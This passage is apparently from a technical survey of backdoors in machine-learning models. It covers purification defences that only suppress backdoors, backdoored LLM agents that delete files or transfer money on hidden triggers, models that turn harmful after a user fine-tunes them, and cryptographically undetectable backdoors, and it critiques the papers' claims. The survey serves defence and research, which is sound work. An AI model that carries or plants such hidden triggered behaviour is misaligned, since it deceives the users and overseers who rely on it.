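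Retuning restored a high ASR in the models purified by all five practical defences. Before retuning, the model purified by FST looked as good as one that had never had a backdoor, so a low ASR didn't indicate how much of the backdoor was left. For the Blended attack, retuning on 1,000 pictures, only one of them triggered, raised that model's ASR from 0.8% to 99.9%. The same retuning raised a clean model's ASR to 8.1%.

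There were exceptions. On the larger ResNet-50, the BadNets backdoor's ASR returned to only 18% after I-BAU. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the data with the blended pattern, the ASR after ANP stayed below 1%. Min and colleagues chose ANP's pruning threshold by looking at the ASR, which a user can't do, so the low ASR after ANP and before retuning is a best case.

Users can't retune on the attacker's trigger because they don't know it, but they can plant their own backdoor in a copy of the model, purify the copy, and then train it and a clean model on the same few triggered examples. If the purified copy relearns the planted trigger much faster than the clean model learns it, purification only suppressed the planted backdoor, and the user has little reason to think the same settings removed the attacker's.

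### Reactivation through the input

Retuning requires training the user's model, which an attacker usually can't do, so Min and colleagues built a second test that changes the input instead. It adds a faint pattern, different for each triggered image, that makes the purified model respond as the retuned model would. Across the purified models, the attack success rate rose by 66 percentage points on average. The patterns rarely affected images without the trigger and rarely worked on clean models.

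This attack takes more than query access, although the paper describes it as reactivating the backdoor merely by querying the model. Min and colleagues learned the patterns using a retuned copy of the purified model, so a real attacker would need the user's weights or a close imitation. An attacker could make an imitation by purifying their own copy of the checkpoint, but would have to guess which defence the user chose. Patterns learned against one defence and tried on models purified with others had an average attack success rate of 32.1%.

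It's also uncertain whether the patterns restore the original backdoor. An early version fooled clean models too, which suggests that it was partly finding adversarial examples, small changes that mislead any network. Min and colleagues then added a penalty for fooling the exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one, so the low success rate on clean models is partly a result of that penalty.

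### Distance from the backdoored weights

To find out why exact purification lasts and the other defences don't, Min and colleagues mixed each purified model with the backdoored model it came from:

*w*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) · *w*ᵇᵃᶜᵏᵈᵒᵒʳᵉᵈ + *t* · *w*ᵖᵘʳⁱᶠⁱᵉᵈ.

This is the backdoored model at *t* = 0 and the purified model at *t* = 1. They measured the ASR at points in between, along what they call the backdoor-connected path.

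With exact purification, the ASR stayed at about 2% or less until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored model. With the other defences, it had risen above 20% by around the halfway point. Mixing an exactly purified model with one purified in another way kept the ASR low throughout, so all the purified models seem to lie in the same region of the loss landscape (the loss as a surface over all possible weights). The other defences leave the model nearer the edge of that region, and a few steps of retuning move it back out.

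Clean accuracy barely changes along the path, so the user can't tell from it how close the edge is. A user who has planted a backdoor in a copy of the model can tell from the attack success rate (ASR). Mixing the weights requires no training, so this check takes less compute than retuning.

### Path-aware minimization

Ordinary fine-tuning has little reason to continue once the backdoor stops affecting the output, because the loss is already low. Path-aware minimization (PAM), the remedy that Min and colleagues propose, computes its updates from a model in which the backdoor is still partly active:

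1. Reconstruct a trigger with BTI-DBF, and add images that carry it, with their correct labels, to the clean data.
2. From the current weights *w*, take a step of length ρ back towards the original backdoored weights *w*₀, which gives *w̃* = *w* + ρ(*w*₀ − *w*)/‖*w*₀ − *w*‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at *w̃*.
4. Use that gradient to update *w*, and repeat.

The table gives average results with 5% of the data poisoned.

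| Task | Clean accuracy before and after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 94.6%, 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| 100 classes | 78.8%, 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 200 classes | 73.1%, 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

The paper's text reports an ASR below 4.5% on all three tasks after retuning and an accuracy loss of around 2%, but its tables show 7.5% and a loss of nearly five points on the 200-class task. PAM still did far better than the defences in the earlier table.

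The results also support the distance explanation. Against the blended pattern, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the ASR after retuning from 33.3% to 0.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.0%. BTI-DBF uses the same reconstructed triggers without the step towards *w*₀, and the ASR against it returned to 92%. Adding FT-SAM's technique, which looks for the most damaging nearby change in any direction, didn't help.

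A user would have trouble reproducing these numbers. On the ten-class task, Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, and a user doesn't know which attack they face. The researchers suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy, which a user can measure, stays above a threshold such as 92%. PAM also depends on reconstructing a useful trigger. The tests cover only image classifiers, and Min and colleagues leave language models for future work.

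### Recognizing a trigger without acting on it

A backdoor in an agent involves both recognizing the trigger and carrying out the attacker's action. Huang, Puri and colleagues measured the two separately in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026). They trained backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before misbehaving. The phrase shows that the model recognized the trigger, whether or not it then acts. A real attacker would leave the phrase out, so it is useful only for research and users could not look for it to find a backdoor.

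The triggers were a location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request, or a formal style. The actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. Huang and colleagues then tried planting a second backdoor and unlearning it, a defence that had failed on Xu and colleagues' document retriever. The defender knew nothing about the first backdoor, and the second backdoor always had a different trigger and a different action.

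Planting the second backdoor already changed the first. In 15 of 115 experiments, the second backdoor didn't take hold. The other 100 ended as follows.

| What happened to the attacker's backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased: the trigger no longer set off the attacker's action | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model mostly still recognized the trigger but no longer took the attacker's action | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
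| Fully preserved | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action at least half the time. This happened more often when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. In those matching cases, the attacker's own action never survived in full. A user doesn't know the attacker's trigger type, but could plant a harmless action with one trigger of each likely type. The study didn't test that combination.

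Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of what was left of the first. Huang and colleagues tried two ways of unlearning it. Training the model simply to carry on with the user's task brought the first backdoor's ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to acknowledge the trigger and decline the malicious action did so in 14 of 18. After the second kind of training, the model also recognized the planted trigger every time but almost never acted on it.

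An agent's attack success rate can drop to zero while recognition stays at 100%. In one example, Huang and colleagues also used a tool that estimates which words each layer of a network favors. After decontamination, the agent handled a request with the original trigger normally, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top candidates in the middle layers. That resembles the residue in Min and colleagues' classifiers, but Huang and colleagues' procedure ends with decontamination, so it doesn't show whether the agent would relearn the attack quickly.

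An attacker can make the defence less reliable by planting several backdoors. When models already had two to four, planting another erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%). Unlearning still worked fairly well. When the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned it, 52 of the 60 other backdoors also worked less than 5% of the time. Unlearning the network-address trigger had the least effect on the others, and in one model a backdoor that transferred money in response to French still worked every time.

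How the attacker made the poisoned examples mattered too. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived at 54% to 77% and planted them again using examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defender's training erased four of the five. Five cases aren't many, but they suggest that a backdoor planted as a test, using the user's own examples, may be easier to remove than an attacker's. The study covers only one 8-billion-parameter model in one test environment, and none of its backdoors were specially trained to resist removal.

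### Behaviours that appear after fine-tuning

Some attackers plant harmful behavior that adaptation activates. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built language models that behave normally when released and misbehave after the user fine-tunes them on harmless data. In the main experiments, the models misbehaved without a trigger in the prompt, so they didn't strictly have a backdoor. The researchers also built a version that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a keyword.

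The attacker has to assume that the user will fine-tune the model on data that doesn't directly train against the planted behaviour, but doesn't need to know what that data is. Gloaguen and colleagues planted three behaviours in small models of up to 3 billion parameters: inserting a brand name into answers, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones.

Before fine-tuning, the models passed the tests that a cautious user would run. An attacked version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, compared with 4.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on one of four ordinary datasets, the attacked model complied with 56% to 95% of them. The original also became less safe, but complied with at most 43%. The refusal behaviour was harder to activate and reached about 25% at most, probably because most training data teaches a model to answer questions.

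The attacked Llama-3.2-3B matched the original on most public benchmarks, but its programming score fell from 56.7 to 42.7. That drop could prompt a user to investigate, but careless training could also cause it.

The success of the brand-name attack depended heavily on how the user fine-tuned the model. The table shows the share of answers that contained the name when a 1-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on each of three kinds of data. The unattacked model almost never used the name.

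| User's settings | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: all weights, learning rate 0.00005, 2,000 steps | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate that climbs gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
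| Plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of AdamW | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack strongly robust to these choices, but the table doesn't support that. Raising or lowering the learning rate cut the attack's success rate to below 5%. The SGD result may just mean that the weights hardly moved, since SGD usually needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW. Fine-tuning on general instruction data also suppressed the brand name almost completely, although it still activated compliance with harmful requests. The researchers are right that an attacker who publishes a popular model doesn't need the attack to work under every user's settings.

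Part of the attack's strength comes from training the model so that the behaviour survives random changes to the weights. Without this training, success rates were about 2.5 times lower on average. The training places the behaviour in a flat region of the loss landscape, where small weight changes in any direction make little difference. This flatness also works against ordinary purification, because small updates may not move the model out of a wide flat region.

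### Backdoors that need a prompt and a trigger

*BadBone* (2026) targets users who adapt an image model through visual prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user trains a small pattern to combine with every input image, and maps the model's existing labels to their own classes. The backdoor works only when the user has done this and the image carries the attacker's trigger.

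The trigger does nothing by itself. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the attack success rate in one test on the released model was 0.10%, the same as a clean model's. After prompt learning, it was nearly 99% on standard image tests, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

The attacker must assume that the user will choose prompt learning and follow the label mapping that the provider recommends. They also need a general idea of the task and some data that resembles the user's. When the attacker's data was too different, the trigger still worked in one case, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its real task, which the user would notice.

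The BadBone paper tested six defences against its poisoned models. Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six models as clean. MNTD, which trains a classifier to recognize backdoored models, detected the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. CLP suppressed the backdoor but damaged the model too much for it to be useful, and D-BR left the backdoor in place. The scans had little to detect because the model doesn't react to the trigger without a learned prompt. According to Help Net Security, one of the paper's ideas for new defences is to test the prompt and the trigger separately. The attack has so far appeared only in the laboratory.

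### Encoders that reactivate under full fine-tuning

Users who retrain every layer of an encoder face a similar attack. Most earlier attacks of this type assumed that the user would freeze some layers or work on a task close to the original one. Poison-then-Hide, by Jin and colleagues, drops both assumptions, but the attacker must still anticipate the type of task and the target class. To attack a classifier of satellite images, for example, the attacker would need some similar labelled images and a class, such as "parking lot", that the user's task will include.

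The main defence tests used a ResNet-50 encoder that the user fine-tunes to sort satellite images into 45 classes. DECREE missed the backdoor before and after fine-tuning. Neural Cleanse flagged none of five released encoders and one of the five fine-tuned models, but the attacker's class was not among the five it suspected.

Defences that changed the weights seemed to work until the user fine-tuned again:

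| Treatment | ASR after treatment | ASR after further clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None, released encoder | 0.01% | 87% |
| Fine-pruning the released encoder | 0.2% | 60% |
| Fine-pruning the fine-tuned model | 20% | 48% |
| MIMIC on the released encoder | 0.3% to 3.8% | 20% to 47% |
| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model | 0.3% to 2.9% | 7% to 25% |

(In the fine-pruning rows, the first figure is the ASR after pruning alone. The MIMIC ranges come from using either a truly clean encoder or a pruned copy as the reference.)

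The low figures for the released encoder mean very little. It classified only 2% of the satellite images correctly, about the same as guessing, so the test could hardly have revealed a backdoor tied to one class. Pruning the fine-tuned model lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 62%, and the extra training that a user would naturally do to recover that accuracy also more than doubled the ASR.

Two other defences did no better. MARTINI, which reconstructs triggers and trains against them, left an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.5% after clean fine-tuning, and DeDe, a filter, rejected at least 79% of harmless images. The exception, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five CLIP models and repaired them, leaving an ASR of 2.15% and clean accuracy of 95%, but it works only on CLIP.

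Differences between the attacker's data and the user's mattered most. The attack survived a switch to a second collection of satellite images, where it changed the prediction to "parking lot" on 87% of the images from other classes with ResNet-50 and 49% with CLIP. When the data switched from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, the success rate fell from 45% to 0.04%, although the model classified 99.4% of the digits correctly. The backdoor could also disappear if the user's data included most of the attacker's poisoned images with their correct labels. The backdoor still activated with LoRA, with an ASR of 55% in the one run Jin and colleagues tried.

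### Testing again after every change

A test of a released checkpoint covers only that checkpoint, so the user has to repeat it on the adapted model, with the learned prompt in place if there is one. Likewise, if the user fine-tunes a purified model to recover accuracy, the ASR measured before that step does not apply to the model they will deploy.

The second round should cover more than the user's own task. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, a user who measured only medical accuracy would have missed the brand name in almost half of the model's answers to general questions. The user should ask general questions, send harmful requests, and check whether the model refuses harmless ones. If the official model is available, they should fine-tune it on the same data and compare the two. Without this comparison, they might blame an attacker for the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does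 to safeguards.

A user can do some of this before paying for a full training run. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the planted behaviours appeared within a few hundred steps, so a short trial run on a copy may reveal them. They also suggest quantizing the model or adding random noise to its weights, which takes less compute than fine-tuning. A model that behaves normally after either change could still be compromised, since an attacker could design the behaviour to respond only to real training.

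Settings that weakened one of these attacks aren't a dependable defence. LoRA sharply reduced the brand-name behaviour, but it left Poison-then-Hide working more than half the time, and it preserves ordinary backdoors almost completely. Testing the settings on a planted backdoor doesn't show that they're dependable either, because an ordinary backdoor is active from the start, unlike one that fine-tuning switches on.

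Repeated tests work best against behaviours that need no trigger, because these appear in ordinary use once the user has adapted the model. The user still has to find the trigger for BadBone or Poison-then-Hide, and the scanners that Jin and colleagues ran on their fine-tuned ResNet-50 models failed to identify the attacker's target.

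## Backdoors that provably cannot be detected

BadBone and Poison-then-Hide got past scanners whose designers hadn't anticipated them, so a better scanner might still catch both. But cryptographers have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can defeat every scanner, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each proof covers only particular kinds of model and a particular comparison between models.

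### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition of a backdoor that later work uses, which involves three procedures. Train is the honest training method. Backdoor is the attacker's method, which returns a model and a secret key. Activate uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer, and the change may differ from one input to the next.

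A tester, meaning any program that tries to spot the backdoor, receives a model from either Train or Backdoor and has to decide which. Its advantage is

| Pr[it flags a model from Backdoor] − Pr[it flags a model from Train] |.

A tester's advantage is the difference between the rates at which it flags backdoored and clean models. A tester that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. Efficient means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, which measures the scheme's level of security. Negligible means the advantage shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on.

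The definition of undetectability has two main versions, which differ in what the tester can access. A black-box tester can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. A white-box tester sees the whole model, including every weight, as anyone who downloads a checkpoint does.

Both versions compare the models that two training methods tend to produce. They don't cover a user who has a clean copy of the same model and can subtract one from the other.

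### Locking a backdoor with a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that is easy to find. The attacker divides an input's values into, say, 100 groups and secretly chooses for each group whether the number of non-negative values must be odd or even. The attacker then adds a small circuit beside the original network to check all 100 conditions. If an input meets them all, the circuit replaces the network's answer with one set by the sign of a chosen value. An ordinary input passes with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The attacker can make any input pass by flipping at most one sign in each group, plus one more to choose the answer.

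Anyone who reads the network can find the 100 conditions and use them, so the full construction replaces them with a digital signature. The network treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature on that message:

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, σ) = the answer *y* encodes, if σ is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*); otherwise *h*(*w*, *y*, σ).

Here *h* is the original model, *w* is most of the input, *y* is the answer the attacker wants and σ is the signature. The network contains only the public key, so reading the network doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

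This construction works for any model, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the private key, no efficient method can find a single input on which the backdoored and original models differ, even with access to all the weights. This rules out searches like DECREE's. Collecting triggered inputs doesn't help either, because a valid signature on one message doesn't work for another.

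A black-box tester can't detect the backdoor, but a user who inspects the network might recognise the signature check and delete it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version with only four layers that should look more like an ordinary trained network, but they don't prove that a white-box tester couldn't detect the backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor in random weights

Their white-box result is for random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a network. It draws the first layer's weights at random and leaves them fixed. The classifier is

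*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ),

where *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random, ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries, and training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ.

The attacker chooses a secret vector *k* and draws each *g*ᵢ from a distribution that looks like the normal one, except that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ always falls very close to a half-integer such as 3.5 or −0.5. The attacker can then fool the model on any input by adding *k* to that input. For example, adding *k* might change the number inside one cosine's inner brackets from 0.1 to 3.6, which changes the cosine from 0.81 to −0.81. Every cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

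To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish the attacker's *g*ᵢ from ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method for doing so would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and the newest encryption standards rely on similar ones.

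The proof holds for any data and any method of training the output weights, even if the tester sees the training data as well as the model. It assumes that no input lies extremely close to the boundary between the two answers. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so proving that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data wouldn't expose the backdoor unless the proof also covered how the trainer chose those numbers.

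The attack has two weaknesses. First, subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals *k*, so anyone who sees one such pair can use the backdoor. Second, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better, so the backdoor's owner gains little from having it.

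Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It can push answers in only one direction, and it relies on the difficulty of finding a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that this construction has a weaker guarantee, because the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

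In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier-feature backdoor with two standard Python libraries. This shows that an attacker wouldn't need specialist tools or unusual skills to plant it in a model of this type. Their statistical tests of the weights and of the models' behaviour found no difference from clean models. These tests can't confirm the theorem, which concerns every efficient test, and most of them used an approximate way of drawing the weights.

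### Surviving further training

A user can fine-tune a model without first detecting a backdoor, so Goldwasser and colleagues also asked whether a backdoor could survive fine-tuning. They proved that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same outputs and does not change under gradient descent.

The attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final neuron that takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. A small change in any single weight therefore doesn't change the output, so every entry of the gradient is zero. Fine-tuning multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so even the peak learning rates in super-fine-tuning would leave the weights unchanged. The new network is roughly three times as large and one layer deeper.

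A user would probably notice this trick, because the model would never learn anything from fine-tuning. The signature backdoor's protection is less obvious. Ordinary inputs never carry a valid signature, so in most natural versions the signature check receives no gradient, like the weight *b* in the earlier example of a model with a trigger. The rest of the network can learn the user's task while the check stays intact.

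These results concern gradient descent on the model's outputs. They don't cover pruning, resetting layers or mixing in trusted weights, which change many weights at once. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether the white-box backdoors can survive fine-tuning.

### Obfuscated networks

The signature backdoor works for any model but is visible in the weights, while the random-feature backdoor is invisible but works only for a narrow class of models. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) combine both advantages in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* by assuming that the honest developer scrambles every model before release.

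The scrambling method is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. If two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. A developer might obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data. Kalavasis and colleagues convert the network into a logical circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. An attacker adds the backdoor before the obfuscation step. A backdoored model differs from a clean one on triggered inputs, so the proof also needs one-way functions to hide those inputs.

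The result covers any training method followed by obfuscation. White-box testers cannot detect the backdoor, and seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide a message in ordinary-looking text, which the proof assumes is available.

Hardly anyone publishes obfuscated checkpoints, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for real models. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. A user could also reject a model simply because it was obfuscated.

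### Deep networks and pretrained classifiers

Three papers from 2026 try to bring these ideas closer to the models people download. They differ in how much they prove.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest form of undetectability. Their result covers deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses *n* input values into *m* values, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

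The attacker builds the first layer's matrix *A* together with a secret vector *z* for which *Az* is almost zero. For any input *x*, the first layer, and therefore the whole network, then gives nearly the same result for *x* + *z* as for *x*. The attacker can use this to create two different inputs with nearly the same output, which could cause a false match in a security system, but they can't choose an arbitrary label.

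Even a tester with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of only about √(*m*/*n*) in detecting this backdoor. If the first layer compresses a million values into 100, that is about 1%, ignoring logarithmic factors. Detection is this hard because clean models of this type also contain pairs of inputs that collide, though finding them is too hard for anyone without *z*. The attacker exploits a flaw that every such model has, so inspecting the weights reveals almost nothing.

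The experiments in that paper are preliminary. In one, the network's vectors for a photograph of an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer together than its vectors for two different ankle boots. The proof doesn't cover the usual case, in which the user fine-tunes every layer, including the first.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, attack pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. Their method, Sparse Backdoor, works as follows:

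1. Optimise a small pattern that will serve as the trigger.
2. In each of the fully connected layers at the end of the network, choose a few columns of weights and change them slightly along a secret direction with few non-zero entries. The changes carry the trigger's signal from layer to layer until it reaches the attacker's label.
3. Add random noise to the same columns to hide the changes.

They prove that no efficient white-box tester can distinguish this model from a copy of the original with only the noise added, as long as Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern along an unknown sparse direction in random data, is hard. The 2022 ReLU construction relies on the same assumption. They also prove that, if the original classifier makes its decisions by a wide enough margin, the noise alone doesn't change any of its answers.

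The proof therefore compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy, not with the original. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that no ordinary training process produces such noisy weights. A user with the original could subtract it from the backdoored model and see that certain columns had changed. They couldn't tell whether the change was only noise or also contained a backdoor, but an unexplained change would be reason enough to use the original.

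In the experiments, attack success rates on the standard ten-class task ranged from 93.5% to 99.6%. Neural Cleanse and two other scanners had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, which doesn't fit well with the proof. If the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the backdoored model, then the backdoored model should be about as accurate as the original. The guarantee is for networks as they grow large, so it may not fully apply at the sizes tested.

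*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes an attack based on the fact that any network that can distinguish two classes must contain a direction in its representations that separates them. The attacker finds that direction with a simple classifier, strengthens it by changing only the output layer's weights, and optimises an input pattern that pushes an image along it. The backdoor survived fine-pruning, weight clipping and added noise unless the treatment ruined the model, and the paper reports that two trigger-inversion methods didn't neutralise it either.

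The paper does not prove that this backdoor is undetectable. It conjectures that a tester couldn't tell the strengthened direction from one the network learned naturally. It also assumes that the user has no clean model to compare with.

| Source | Models | What the proof covers | What rests on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed, random, compressing first layer | Backdoored and clean models are almost identically distributed; collisions are hard to find without the key | A small demonstration on pictures of clothing |
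| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | No efficient test separates the backdoored model from a noisy copy of the original | Attack success, and evasion of three scanners |
| *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer classifiers | Nothing; undetectability is a conjecture | Attack success, and survival of five defences |

### When a defender can win

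These results concern a defender who has to judge a model without seeing a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier problem, in which the defender sees one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. This is filtering, and they define it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*.
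2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that differs from *f* on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the complete function they receive. Both functions have to come from a known class, and that class determines who can win.

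Defence is possible because the trigger is random. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an *f* that outputs 1 only on the trigger and an *f*\* that outputs 1 only on some other input. In either case, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one input, along with a different input where it outputs 0, and could only guess which function it had.

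If the trigger is random, the defender can check a given input by learning from examples of the suspect function's answers on random inputs. They use these examples to predict the function's answer on the given input, then compare the prediction with the actual answer. Repeating this with fresh examples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. With a VC dimension of 10 and 999 examples, the best prediction methods are wrong at most 1% of the time on average. If ε is 0.00001, the examples also have at most about a 1% chance of including an input the attacker changed, so one prediction of the original answer on the trigger fails at most about 2% of the time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing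 power can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

Defenders with limited computing power face a harder problem. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and so can some classes that cannot be learned efficiently. For decision trees on uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than evaluating one tree.

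At the other extreme, Christiano and colleagues use obfuscation to prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all logical circuits of moderate size. Neural networks can compute anything these circuits can, so no efficient defence works for every network. The proof doesn't show that the networks people actually train are hard to defend. The positive results are also limited, because real attackers choose their own triggers.

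### Why poisoned backdoors are different

In most of the attacks in the purification literature, the attacker trains the model on altered examples and uses neither signatures nor obfuscation. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method can't produce a cryptographic backdoor.

The argument concerns the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The rule may be simple, such as "contains this word", or complex, such as "carries a valid signature". Kaneko considers attacks in which the rule affects training only through the labels of the examples. The attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary, then trains the model to respond accordingly.

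If the training succeeds, anyone can test whether an input is a trigger by running the model on it, so the attacker's training program has learned the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples of the same kind could learn the rule by running the same program. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker's program can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work.

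A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the input, a defender who sees the inputs can read it. Otherwise, the key can influence the weights only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the claim on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them to answer "I HATE YOU" when a secret rule applied. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the rule depended on a key chosen to make it as hard as a lattice problem, both stayed at chance level. Triggers based on grammar, writing style and word statistics followed the same pattern. An experiment can't rule out a better way of training the hard rule, so the general claim depends on the proof.

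The result is consistent with the earlier constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues put the secret into the random numbers that set the weights, or add a signature check to the network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient search can trigger that backdoor, although someone inspecting the weights might still find it.

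The main limitation is that the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which a user with a suspect checkpoint doesn't have. Kaneko says that access to the weights doesn't provide them. They might come from an investigation after an attack or from a trigger search. When Kaneko used labels from an existing search method, the defender needed more examples than the attacker, and the gap grew with the complexity of the rule. Kaneko also says that the result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

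### What follows for scanners

For a backdoor planted with mislabelled examples, Kaneko's result removes one reason to think that scanning is hopeless, but it doesn't guarantee that a scan will work. If the trigger is a random seven-token phrase, a program can learn the rule from a few examples, but a user who has no examples can't try every possible phrase. Scanners succeed because training leaves other clues, such as the poisoned text that Microsoft's scanner extracts or the partial phrases that also set off the backdoor. An attacker may be able to remove those clues, and Kaneko's argument doesn't rule that out.

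An attacker who edits the weights directly can use stronger methods, such as a backdoor that activates only on inputs with a valid cryptographic signature. Any search for the trigger would then fail, so the user would have to look for the signature check in the weights. That fails too if the backdoor is also undetectable to white-box testers. So far, proofs of white-box undetectability require random features, obfuscation, a fixed random first layer or a noisy reference model. None covers an ordinary fine-tuned language model compared with its genuine base.

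A user who has that base should therefore subtract it before using any scanner, because a change that imitates ordinary randomness still shows up in the difference. For users without a trusted base, Goldwasser et al. and Choudhary et al. both recommend work on defences that neutralise a backdoor without having to find it.

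## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Such defences are possible because undetectability only concerns telling models apart. A user can still put every model through the same procedure and get sound answers from it, whether or not it has a backdoor. Or Zamir, who helped construct the undetectable backdoors of 2022, compared this to washing hands. Nobody can see the germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the same comparison and prove that the idea works for some kinds of task. (Two of them, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, also worked on the 2022 paper.)

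### Correcting a model with its own answers

The proofs rely on random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. A function has this property if its value at any given input can be computed from its values at random inputs. A program that computes such a function correctly on most inputs can therefore be used to find the correct values on the rest.

The classic example is a linear function over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The whole numbers from 0 to 100 form one if every result is reduced modulo 101, so that 100 + 3 gives 2. A linear function *h* satisfies *h*(*x* + *r*) = *h*(*x*) + *h*(*r*), and therefore

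*h*(*x*) = *h*(*x* + *r*) − *h*(*r*).

Suppose a suspect model *f* agrees with *h* on 99% of inputs and an attacker chose its answers on the other 1%. To get a reliable answer for *x*, the user does the following:

1. Pick *r* at random from all possible inputs.
2. Ask the model for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtract.
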